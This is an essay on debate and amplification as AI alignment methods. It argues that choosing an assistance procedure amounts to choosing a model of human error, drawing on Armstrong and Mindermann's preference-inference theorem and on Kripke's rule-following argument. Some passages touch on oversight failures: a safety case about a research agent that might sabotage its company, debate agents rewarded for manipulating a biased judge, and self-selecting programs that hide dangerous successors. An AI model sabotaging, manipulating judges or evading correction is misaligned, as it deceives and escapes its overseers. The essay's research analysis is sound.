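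The list is an error model stated in words. A designer who accepts it will distrust raw judgments that are hasty, uninformed, or about questions too large for the person answering. The point about communities is different, because an outsider could not discover how much a trustee should return in a particular village, even with unlimited time to reflect. Somebody would have to ask the villagers how much a trustee *should* return, and Irving and Askell note that this may get a different answer from asking how much most trustees *do* return.

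Christiano had asked for more than a list of common causes of error, because such a list does not show which judgments are errors. Irving and Askell include favouring one's own group as a bias, but most people see nothing wrong with a mother who spends more on her daughter than on a stranger's child. Someone still has to decide which cases of favouritism are bias and which are loyalty.

In debate, the agents and the judge identify mistakes case by case. For example, one agent may argue that favouritism influenced the judge. If she agrees and changes her mind for good, her earlier judgment counts as a mistake. The advantage over writing an error model by hand is that nobody has to anticipate every case. But this works only if judges recognize their biases when someone points them out.

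### When the judge is part of the problem

Irving and Askell were not confident that people would drop biased judgments after hearing the best objections. They thought debate could either reduce a judge's bias or strengthen it. A biased judge who is willing to adjust could reach unbiased verdicts, because an honest agent would expose the bias. But a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed would reward agents for confirming them, and the agents' best strategy might then be quite malicious. They suggested that debate may improve only judges above some threshold of ability and make the rest worse.

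They describe this threshold as only an intuition. It might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. They also did not know whether ordinary people are above it. Irving and colleagues had already worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

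Whether a judge is good enough can also depend on the rules of the debate. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout picked the lying expert because they misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt and ask for explanations, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two informal debates prove very little, but a single exchange could have cleared up the first judge's misunderstanding.

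Experiments like these need an answer key, and many moral questions don't have one. Irving and Askell suggest a partial substitute, based on a study in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 otherwise comparable résumés with either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly affected the chance of a reply. Most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so an experimenter can recognize a mistake without knowing which applicant deserves the job. The experimenter could then test whether a few rounds of debate make the difference in replies disappear. The test still relies on that agreement for part of its model of error, and it would not help with a bias that most people share and approve of.

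Irving and Askell also say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination of processes in which reasoning has only a limited role. Removing a person's biases might not reveal a consistent set of values. Irving and Askell are somewhat hopeful because a judge can follow a conversation without having consistent values, but they do not claim that debate will work with such a judge. They want an AI to recognize when people still disagree after reflection, and then to choose something acceptable under either view or wait.

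### A holiday debate with one answer changed

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Irving and Askell expand the example into a tree of possible arguments. A smaller version shows how much can depend on the answer at a single leaf.

Suppose Ines's raw judgment is that she should go to Bali. Bob argues for Bali and Alice for Alaska. Alice has three possible objections, and Bob has one good reply to each. After each reply, Ines has one leaf question left to answer.

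| Alice's objection | Bob's reply | Leaf question | Ines's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your passport won't arrive in time. | The express service takes two weeks. | Is the fee worth paying? | Yes |
| Bali is too hot. | You prefer too hot to too cold. | Is that true? | Yes |
| You hate jet lag. | Ten days is long enough to adjust. | Is it long enough for you? | Yes |

Bali wins if Bob can answer every objection x with a reply y that satisfies Ines, or ∀x ∃y H(Bali, x, y) = 1. Here he can, so her raw judgment was right. If she had initially preferred Alaska, that judgment would have been a mistake.

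If only her first answer changes, and Ines thinks the express fee is too high, Bob has no other reply when Alice raises the passport, and Alaska wins. Ines's raw preference for Bali is now a mistake, and a raw preference for Alaska would have been right, although she feels the same about heat and jet lag as before.

Ines's answer about the fee is itself a raw judgment. Bob could point out that the fee is tiny compared with the cost of the trip, and she might change her mind. But his objection would only produce another leaf question, such as whether the comparison is a good reason to pay. Since the debate has to stop somewhere, it always relies on an answer that Ines gives without further help.

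A real debate would also cover only one row of the table. Alice would choose the objection most likely to succeed, so Ines would never hear the other two. Whether Ines's raw judgment counts as a mistake therefore depends partly on what she would have said in debates that never took place.

### Two meanings of "correct"

Ines could be wrong about how long the express service takes. If it takes five weeks, her passport will be late whatever she believes after a debate. It is harder to say how she could be wrong about whether the fee is worth paying, unless being wrong means that she would change her mind after considering it further.

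This difference corresponds to two ways of understanding debate. On the *definitional reading*, the assisted judgment makes an answer correct. On the *evidential reading*, the assisted judgment is only good evidence that an answer is correct, and something else makes it correct. A machine that follows assisted judgments might act the same way on either reading, but a perfectly conducted debate could reach the wrong answer only on the evidential reading.

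Some passages support the definitional reading. Irving and Askell write that any alignment scheme is also "a proposed definition of what it means to be aligned". Irving and colleagues say they have "no a priori definition of honesty", so they cannot simply reward both agents for being honest. Their only test for whether a judge can correctly judge a statement is whether anything more would change the judge's mind.

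Other passages make sense only on the evidential reading. Irving and Askell believe that the right answer still "exists as a meaningful concept" when people can't provide it. They hypothesize that optimal play, meaning the argument most convincing to a human, leads to true and useful answers. This hypothesis could be false only if being true is different from being convincing. Their plan to score judges against known answers and their worry that debate might amplify a judge's biases also require a standard outside the debate.

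The passages are compatible if the definition applies to an ideal that nobody can carry out. Irving and Askell present debate as an algorithm meant to approximate reflective equilibrium. On this view, the correct answer about the fee is what Ines would say with all her limits removed, and what she says after a short debate is evidence of it. She can then be wrong by her own standards, and debate can make her more wrong. This is probably the best reading of their paper, but it relies on the ideal they had doubts about. If Ines's answer after unlimited reflection depended on which argument she heard first, there would be no fact about her reflective judgment for a debate to reveal.

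### How researchers put the target in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute adopted the evidential reading in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They imagine a computation, M, that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every path. M would take far too much computation to run.

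Buhl and colleagues' case then needs two claims, that debate gives almost the same outputs as M and that M's outputs are mostly true. They treat the second claim as a hypothesis, whereas on the definitional reading the full tree's verdict would be correct by definition. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and they require the human input to have "bounded systematic error with respect to reality". They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

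They can speak this plainly about reality partly because they exclude questions that involve value judgments. In mathematics, they could compare judges' answers with known ones. Elsewhere they could check for known biases, though they admit that judges may also have biases nobody has noticed. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a later post from the institute, also treats systematic human error as a weak point and explores ways to make debate more robust to it.

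"Scalable oversight" means methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. UK AISI describes it as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". This implies a simple model of human error, in which people go wrong on hard problems but can be trusted on easier ones. The model may fail even on questions that don't involve values. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgment is "systematically flawed".

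Google DeepMind's statement of the target is closer to Irving and Askell's ideal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it "amplified oversight". They want a person's feedback on an AI's output to be as good as if the person understood all of the AI's reasons and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". The phrase "the correct decision" suggests that there is one for reflection to find. But when they discuss bias, they describe poor decisions as ones that people would not endorse "upon deeper reflection", which fits the definitional reading better.

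Shah and colleagues also accept that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. If this proves to be a problem, they suggest either avoiding situations where the bias is extreme or correcting for it by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. A more ambitious approach would be to learn a model of the relevant biases. For instance, they mention that people rating chatbot answers may prefer longer ones even when the quality is the same.

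This brings back the explicit error model that debate seemed to avoid. As with Dana's lunch orders, the ratings alone won't show how much of the preference for length is a mistake, because longer answers are sometimes more informative.

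## Whether choosing an assistance procedure amounts to choosing an error model

Correcting for raters' preference for long answers requires specifying how strong that preference is. Debate and amplification instead require an *assistance procedure*, a set of rules that fixes what help a person gets, in what order, for how long, and when the answer counts as final. With a little notation, we can show that these rules imply an error model.

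Let J(q) be a person's raw judgment on question q, and let J(q, P) be the same person's judgment after procedure P. A machine that follows J(q, P) overrules the raw judgment on these questions and no others:

M(P) = { q : J(q, P) ≠ J(q) }

M(P) is the set of mistakes that procedure P implies, and J(q, P) supplies the correction for each one. Anyone who adopts P therefore adopts an error model, even if P's rules include nothing about bias. Some false judgments don't count as mistakes under this model, such as a judge's belief that 91 is prime, if the judge still holds it after the debate.

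### What the charge could mean

Every procedure P trivially has a set M(P), including asking people again after they have been drinking or after a night's sleep. Having such a set is no objection to a procedure, because any method that improves on people's raw judgments must change some of them.

A more interesting claim is that choosing P is a normative choice, because it depends on a view about how people ought to form judgments, and no record of how they actually form them could supply that view. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, makes a similar claim about human values in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. He asks whether the way we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and answers by asking whether we want it to. Whether to give weight to the values we show when drunk is a decision that most people would make while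 sober.

The claim that choosing an assistance procedure amounts to choosing an error model is weaker for factual questions with an answer key, because a researcher can try two procedures and keep the one that produces more right answers. The researcher still relies on the norm that true answers are better than false ones, but nobody disputes it. The claim is stronger for questions without an answer key, such as whether a town should keep its swimming pool.

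Debate and amplification would be seriously undermined if choosing P were *as hard* as Christiano's problem of identifying which entries in a complete table of someone's behaviour are mistakes. But a choice can be normative and still be easy. For example, courts let both sides speak, and few people think they should have waited for a theory of human irrationality first.

### Two orders, two verdicts

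Suppose Ruth has to vote on whether her city should make helmets compulsory for adult cyclists. Her raw judgment is yes. She would accept either of two considerations if she heard it alone. One is that adults may take risks with their own bodies, which is why nobody bans mountaineering. The other is that the public pays for many head injuries, which is one reason the law requires seat belts. An adviser could raise these points in either order.

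| | Liberty first (P₁) | Cost first (P₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth hears | Adults may take their own risks, as mountaineers do. | The public pays for head injuries, as it does after car crashes. |
| She concludes | The law should leave adults alone. | The law may require cheap protection. |
| She then hears | But the public pays, and seat belts are compulsory. | But adults may take risks, and mountaineering is legal. |
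| She replies | Seat belts are an exception, because driving needs a licence anyway. | Mountaineering is an exception, because so few people do it. |
| Her verdict | No | Yes |

Ruth's raw judgment counts as a mistake if the adviser uses P₁ and as correct if he uses P₂. Both procedures take the same time and give her the same true information, and a sensible person could give any of her replies. She treats the point she hears first as her rule and the second as an exception to it. When two procedures lead to opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, they always disagree about whether the raw judgment was right, because it must match one of the verdicts and not the other.

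Ruth's case is invented but realistic. In a 1950 survey that Armstrong cites, reversing the order of two questions about foreign reporters turned a minority in favour of press freedom into a large majority. He thinks people try to fit a new issue into one of a few moral frameworks, and that when several would fit, mood or chance can decide which one they use. He would presumably call Ruth's values underdetermined, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask which verdict reveals her real values. He recommends studying the procedure by which people revise their opinions instead of a supposed endpoint that the procedure may never reach.

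The adviser could do better by taking Ruth through both orders, telling her that she reached opposite verdicts, and asking her to resolve the conflict. Most people would probably prefer this procedure, because they think a verdict shouldn't depend on the order of the arguments. That is a good reason, but it is also an assumption about what counts as an error, and it doesn't come from Ruth's behaviour. The adviser also couldn't try every order in a more complicated case, since ten considerations have 3,628,800 possible orders.

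### Does the help free her judgment or override it?

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, from October 2017, Armstrong imagines a simple agent, H, in a world with three buttons. H's complete algorithm is to press the first button until an outsider presses a button marked X, then press the second until the outsider presses X again, and to keep switching in this way for many turns before shutting off.

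Armstrong gives three accounts of what H wants, all of which fit the algorithm equally well. If H wants to press the first button, X is like coercive brain surgery. If it wants to press the second, X is like a release from tiresome social obligations. Or H may always want to do what it is doing, and X changes which button gives it pleasure.

An assistance procedure affects Ruth much as button X affects H. When the liberty-first procedure changed her answer from yes to no, it may have freed her from an unexamined fondness for rules, talked her out of something she cared about, or given her an opinion where she had no settled one. In all three cases, she would have answered yes before and no after.

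Readers objected that H is even less like a person than a thermostat is. One asked about the values of his pen, which stops writing when he presses a button. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially those people haven't examined much, do behave like H, because they shift in response to considerations that may or may not be relevant. This seems right about Ruth and helmets, though it would describe her love for her children poorly. The example therefore shows a problem with some of a person's values, probably including many that bear on unfamiliar policy questions.

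The outward form of the help doesn't settle the matter either. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether it is wrong to have a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Most people would say it isn't, but that brainwashing someone into perfect obedience is. He then asks what happens if the conversation and the brainwashing are the same thing. No human can brainwash most people in ten minutes, but a rule allowing any polite conversation would permit it.

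### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong developed the argument about H into a formal result with Sören Mindermann. Armstrong and Mindermann presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. Their paper describes a person using three objects:

- a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation
- a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1
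- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume the machine knows π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn from observing the person. It still has to work out which compatible pair is correct.

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Any reward function is therefore compatible with anything a person does.

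They use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much reward a machine can lose through this ignorance. A policy's regret is the best achievable total reward minus the total it achieves. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible. For instance, suppose a machine must order soup or pasta for someone, and one dish is worth 1 to them and the other −1. The worst possible regret is 2. If the machine can't tell which dish the person prefers, it can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but no policy can guarantee less.

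Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple hypotheses (Occam's razor) does not solve this problem, though it usually does solve problems of this kind. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Suppose that Dana, who ordered lunch from a screen, now always taps the first dish, whichever it is. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else. Let p_g be the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A minus sign reverses a reward function, or makes a planner treat every reward function as its opposite. At least five pairs then fit her behaviour:

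| Pair | What Dana is like | What to order for her when pasta comes first |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R), the sensible pair | She prefers soup but has a habit of tapping the first dish. | Soup |
| (p_g, R_π) | She chooses perfectly and wants whichever dish comes first. | Pasta |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She always chooses badly and dislikes whichever dish comes first. | Soup |
| (p_π, 0) | She has no preferences and taps the first dish anyway. | Either |
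| (−p, −R) | She prefers pasta but acts as if she preferred soup and had the habit. | Pasta |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs that use R_π or 0 degenerate. To see why these pairs are simple, start with any compatible pair, such as the sensible one. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π. A short program of fixed length can then build each degenerate pair from π. So, for some small constant c,

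K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

This holds for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. The pair (−p, −R) needs only two more minus signs than (p, R). A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a sensible account of what Dana wants from its exact opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could represent the sensible pair with a single character.

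Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't prove this, because nobody has formally defined "sensible", but they give an example of what such a pair would have to contain. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete error model would have to contain the size of the effect for every product and every person. In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be like "humans are fully rational."

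One critic on LessWrong suspected that Occam's razor might be enough after all. In the discussion that followed, the argument that it is not enough turned out to imply that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe either. This is a fair challenge, but it may only show that physicists also rely on something besides simplicity.

People often agree about who is being irrational, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions did not come from observation alone.

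### A similar freedom in choosing the help

The theorem does not apply directly to debate or amplification, because neither tries to infer a hidden reward function. A machine that follows J(q, P) only has to predict what a person would say after receiving a certain kind of help. Its designers need not believe that people approximately maximize some reward, an assumption that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says alignment researchers should move beyond.

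There is a similar freedom in the choice of P, however. The following argument is a reconstruction modelled on the theorem, which is itself only about planners and rewards. Take any set E of yes-or-no questions, and suppose that for each one there is something a person could hear that would change their mind. Let P_E be the procedure that gives the person this material for questions in E, and simply asks for an answer to every other question. Then

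M(P_E) = E.

So for any error model of this kind, there is a procedure that implies the same mistakes. Preferring simple procedures doesn't rule out silly error models either. The shortest procedure is to ask the question and stop, which implies that people are never wrong. Telling people to give the opposite of their real answer takes only a few more words and implies that they are always wrong.

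The parallel is weaker than it may look, for two reasons. First, Dana's five pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so no experiment can distinguish between them. Ruth's two procedures produce different answers, and an experimenter can test whether those answers last, whether changing the order reverses them, and whether she later regrets them. Second, the designers of a debate choose from a few procedures that they can read and discuss, rather than searching through every possible one, and they bring their own normative assumptions. So the theorem, though a serious problem for a machine that has to learn everything from behaviour, is a much smaller one for a committee writing rules.

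These reasons make P easier to choose, but the committee still needs to know which assumptions to use. Defenders of debate and amplification could say that people can judge the procedure for themselves, that it needs only small judgments, or that the choice doesn't matter because reasonable procedures will agree.

### Letting people judge the procedure

Before asking Ruth about helmets, the city could ask her q*, the question of whether procedure P is a good way to decide. If the city relies on J(q*), it is using the kind of unaided judgment that P was supposed to improve. If it relies on J(q*, P), P influences its own evaluation, and a procedure that brainwashed people into obedience would receive the highest rating. If it relies on J(q*, P′), where P′ is another procedure, then someone has to justify P′.

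Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the same regress for an AI that learns its final values. The system seems to need a further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. Armstrong and Mindermann also give some evidence that judgments about rationality are unstable. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested people on a well-known puzzle about risky choices, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one can't simply rely on people's assessment of their rationality, because it depends on their history and on how someone presents the issue.

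Defences of trial by jury and of controlled experiments face the same regress and also have to stop somewhere, and people still have good reasons to prefer these methods to trial by combat. But Ruth's approval would be more reassuring if she gave it under several different procedures, because approval obtained by only one could have the same fault as her verdict on helmets.

### Feedback that may be wrong at every level

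Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has tried to design a learner that could work despite this regress. In *Learning Normativity*, he uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes but learn to tell them from correct usage, although nobody can give them a complete set of rules. Grammar books, what people write, and even what people judge to be correct are all good evidence of what correct English is, but any of them can be wrong.

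This is close to the evidential reading of assisted judgment. Demski wants a machine to treat all human feedback as evidence of this kind, so that it can learn that a piece of feedback was mistaken or meant something different from its first interpretation. People can also be wrong about how to interpret feedback, so the machine should be able to learn about that too, and so on at every higher level. People can't give separate instructions at infinitely many levels, so what the machine learns at one level has to carry over to the others.

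In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains why adding an overseer wouldn't be enough. A system that learns values instead of having them written in may face "the same problem one level up", because somebody must still specify how it learns. If the designers add a separate part to judge the system's reasoning, nothing judges that part. A commenter suggested having one component read a log of the system's thoughts and modify the system, including that component. Demski agreed that this might not take years to build, but he thought it would be hard to combine with his other requirements. The system's trust in a hypothesis could depend on that same trust, and it was unclear how the system should update such beliefs on new evidence.

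Demski's own first attempt uses quantilizers. A quantilizer chooses at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of a range of fairly safe options instead of always taking the best. It needs a scoring rule, a source of safe options and a percentage. Demski lets other quantilizers choose these three things, lets more quantilizers choose what those need, and continues until another round would make no difference, so that no level is the final authority.

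But the process can settle in many different places depending on where it starts, and Demski expects "lots of crazy fixed points" among them. Harmful programs at the start could select innocent-looking but dangerous successors and then disappear, leaving nothing for a human to correct. He also admits that his design permanently fixes how it translates each piece of feedback into an update, so it fails his own requirement that the machine be able to reinterpret feedback. The designer therefore still makes the choice that adding levels seemed to remove, by picking a starting point and a translation rule.

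In the discussion under the post, Demski compared his aim with HCH, an imaginary tree of people consulting copies of themselves. He thought HCH was a reasonable account of amplification but gave people no systematic way to correct a systematic flaw they noticed in its reasoning. A commenter replied that HCH could correct itself if each person had enough time to think, the tree was deep enough and natural language was expressive enough, though he said he might be confused. Even then, HCH would only look for flaws such as a weakness for sad stories if Hugh, the person being copied, were inclined to look for them.

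### Small judgments instead of a theory of bias

The defence that a procedure needs only small judgments is more promising. In the experiment with social security numbers, a researcher who wanted to correct the prices afterwards would need to know how much the digits affected each person's offer for each product. The researcher could prevent the problem just by asking for a price without mentioning the digits. This requires judging that the digits are irrelevant to the value of chocolate, but not measuring or explaining the bias.

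A procedure can also be much shorter than a written model of human error, because the person supplies most of the detail when they answer. This is an advantage over the error models in inverse reinforcement learning, and the strongest reason to think that choosing the procedure P is easier than the 2018 problem.

It works less well when the designer can't remove an influence. The designer can leave out the digits, but Ruth has to hear her two considerations in some order. Choosing the order at random would be fair to both sides, but her verdict would depend on chance. Letting her judge each step separately doesn't help either, because she made sensible judgments at every step in both orders.

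Small choices about the rules can also contain unexamined assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans give an example from value learning, in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. A researcher has to decide whether this counts as an action that reveals the pilot's values. A researcher who uses a ready-made program to recognize actions in the video takes a position on a disputed question about the mind, perhaps without noticing. A debate designer who copies a time limit from an earlier experiment likewise adopts an assumption about when Ruth's answer is final.

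Some tests of a procedure don't require any theory of bias. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that you can't see now but can look at in an hour. You want to predict which side will be showing an hour after that. You start with a probability of ½ for heads, then update when you look. Now suppose you can also turn the coin over when you look at it. You could do the same calculation, but you would be controlling the result instead of learning about it.

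The test is conservation of expected evidence, the rule that your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. If you only look at the coin, that average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, which matches your present probability of heads. If you plan to turn the coin to heads, you expect your later probability to be 1, so a present probability of ½ breaks the rule. A similar test could expose an adviser who picks whichever order will get the verdict he wants from Ruth. But if he committed to one order before knowing its effect, either order could pass.

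### If reasonable procedures agree

Ruth's case is difficult only because two reasonable procedures give opposite answers. If J(q, P) is the same for every P in a collection C of reasonable procedures, a designer can use any procedure in C without knowing which is best.

C can't include every possible procedure, since some would lead a person to almost any answer. Deciding which to exclude is another normative choice, but a much easier one than ranking the procedures that remain. People who disagree about whether Ruth should hear about liberty or cost first can still agree to rule out threats, lies and hypnosis. Even if every procedure in C led to the same answer, that wouldn't prove the answer true, because they might all fail to correct the same blind spot.

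One of Armstrong's readers recalled a legend about the ancient Sumerians that applies the same idea to the problem of drunk values. They were said to reconsider each major decision they made sober when they were drunk, and each one they made drunk when they were sober, and to act only if the two judgments agreed. They didn't have to decide which state was more authoritative, but they still needed a way to handle disagreements between the two.

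A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that where a person's preference is unclear, we should protect their ability to decide for themselves. This is an attractive general policy, but it isn't neutral about helmets, because it would leave cyclists free to choose, which is what Ruth favoured when she heard about liberty first. Keeping the present law would be no more neutral, since the effect would depend on what that law is.

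How hard it is to choose P therefore depends on the question. Where reasonable procedures agree, the designer needs only some broad exclusions, far less than Christiano thought an explicit error model would require. Where they disagree, someone has to decide which of two considered verdicts is mistaken, which is the 2018 problem on fewer questions. Experiments could show how many questions are like Ruth's, but not which of her verdicts to follow.

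### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong responded to his own theorem by looking for good normative assumptions and building them in deliberately. By 2019 he had a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, but people have to supply the right assumptions, the definitions, and the process for combining the results.

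The agenda covers how people inwardly judge imagined actions and events, as well as their preferences about their own preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, partly to find out where the agenda fails. The exercise suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the agenda's. By 2022 Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation, which concerns how an AI should extend a human concept to situations unlike those in which it learned the concept. The 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* discusses whether such an extension is possible and whether there is only one.

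A disadvantage of Armstrong's approach is that someone must write the assumptions well enough for a machine to use, which debate and amplification were meant to avoid. The people who design a debate could still state some of their assumptions openly, as he does, without making them that precise. For Ruth's vote, they might write that the order of the arguments should not affect the verdict, that she should hear both sides for equally long, and that cyclists may do as they like if her verdicts still conflict. Someone who cares more about the cost of head injuries could then object to the last assumption before the vote.

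## Philosophical arguments about defining correctness by idealized judgment

Stating a procedure's assumptions lets people argue about them before a vote, but it doesn't explain why the verdict should then count as correct. Some philosophers explain this by holding that facts about what is good or just *are* facts about what people would want or judge in conditions better than their actual ones. The definitional reading of debate, under which the assisted judgment makes an answer correct, has the same structure. Other philosophers have spent decades looking for faults in views with this structure.

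### Three theories with one structure

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when something hits it. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his 1989 paper, proposed that values are roughly whatever we are disposed to value. His more careful version is a biconditional, a statement that one thing holds if and only if another does:

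x is a value ↔ we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value x.

This leaves a lot open, as Lewis knew, including what valuing is, who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. David Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis's ideal conditions require completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Someone deciding whether to value solitude would have to imagine months of it accurately, but wouldn't need to know any chemistry.

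Lewis's theory reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology. He admitted that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. In a companion paper, Michael Smith (1989) offered a dispositional theory of what is right. He thought such a theory should derive partly from a theory of value, though he wasn't sure Lewis's would work.

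Peter Railton's 1986 theory concerns what is good for a particular person. He imagines that person with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning, then asks what this improved self, as an adviser, would want the actual self to want. In one example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. A better-informed Lonnie would know that he was dehydrated and would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids.

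Reflective equilibrium, the ideal that Irving and Askell adopted for debate, comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from considered judgments, leaving out those they made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain. They then revise their principles and judgments until the two fit together. For example, someone who believes that promises always bind, but also that they should miss a lunch appointment to save a drowning child, has to revise one of those beliefs. Rawls used this method mainly to justify principles, so treating it as a definition of justice goes further than he did.

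| Theory | Biconditional | What the ideal conditions remove |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | x is a value ↔ we would be disposed to value x if we imagined it fully | Poor imagination |
| Railton | x is good for Lonnie ↔ a fully informed Lonnie who reasoned without error would want the actual Lonnie to want x | Ignorance and faulty reasoning |
| Reflective equilibrium, as a definition | A principle is correct ↔ a person would accept it once their principles and considered judgments fit together | Fear, self-interest, hesitation and inconsistency |
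| Debate, on the definitional reading | An answer is correct ↔ the judge would accept it after optimal debate | Ignorance of the best objections |

The right-hand column gives an error model for each theory. The earlier formula for the mistakes a procedure implies applies to all four theories.

A biconditional alone doesn't make judgment the source of correctness. Someone who believes values exist independently of what anyone thinks could accept every line of the table, provided people in ideal conditions always perceive those values accurately. Sobel therefore adds that, on the theories he defends, a person's desires "ground" facts about what is good for them rather than merely tracking them.

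Such theories are attractive because they allow people to be wrong about their own good without requiring values that exist independently of anyone's desires. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and that the marriage would fail, so getting what she wants would not benefit her. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, but it could still be good for them if they would love it. In both cases, informed desire seems a better guide to the person's good than actual desire.

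### Kripke and the man who forgets to carry

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke set out a sceptical argument that threatens any attempt to define correctness by dispositions. He was careful to describe it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*).

Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

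x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57, given what you meant. An obvious reply is that you were already disposed to say 125.

Kripke had three objections to this reply. First, some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. Second, a disposition concerns what you *will* say, while meaning something by "plus" concerns what you *should* say. Third, people are disposed to make mistakes, and this objection matters most for debate.

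Suppose Milo always forgets to carry from the units column, so he answers 115 when asked to add 68 and 57. He may mean addition and have a bad habit, or he may mean a different operation, one without carrying from the units, and perform it perfectly. His answers fit both accounts, just as Dana's lunch orders fit both a taste for soup with a bad habit and a simple taste for pasta.

A defender of dispositions might look at what Milo would say when sober, rested and paying attention. Milo would still say 115. The defender could then require ideal conditions to exclude mistakes too. But to know which of Milo's answers are mistakes, we need to know which operation he means, and his dispositions were supposed to tell us that.

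Debate can help here. One agent can say, "You forgot to carry the 1", and Milo may look again and agree that the answer is 125. People are disposed to correct themselves as well as to answer, and the disposition to correct is surely better evidence of what Milo means.

The difficulty returns when we ask which corrections count. Suppose another judge hears the same objection and insists on 115, and a third starts with 125 but lets a clever agent talk her out of it. If the answer after debate is correct by definition, these judges are right too. The designer would like to exclude debates that mislead the judge, but misleading someone means leading them away from the right answer. This isn't a problem in arithmetic, where we can find the right answer without a debate. But Ruth was for or against compulsory cycle helmets depending on which argument she heard first, and to say that one order misled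 her, we would already need to know whether the law is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* treats two replies to Kripke's sceptic as the most widely discussed attempts to supply the missing fact. One is reductive dispositionalism, which tries to repair the appeal to dispositions. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* defends a version in which a disposition is a real feature of a person that causes their answers and is distinct from those answers. Milo could then have a disposition to add and a separate fault that interferes with it. Somebody still has to identify the disposition "without vacuity or circularity", which the paper leaves to science.

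Researchers might manage this for adding if they found that one process in Milo's brain did sums and another disrupted it. An equivalent discovery about Ruth is harder to imagine, because her sympathy for accident victims and her dislike of interference both affect her verdict, and a brain scan wouldn't show which was the disruption.

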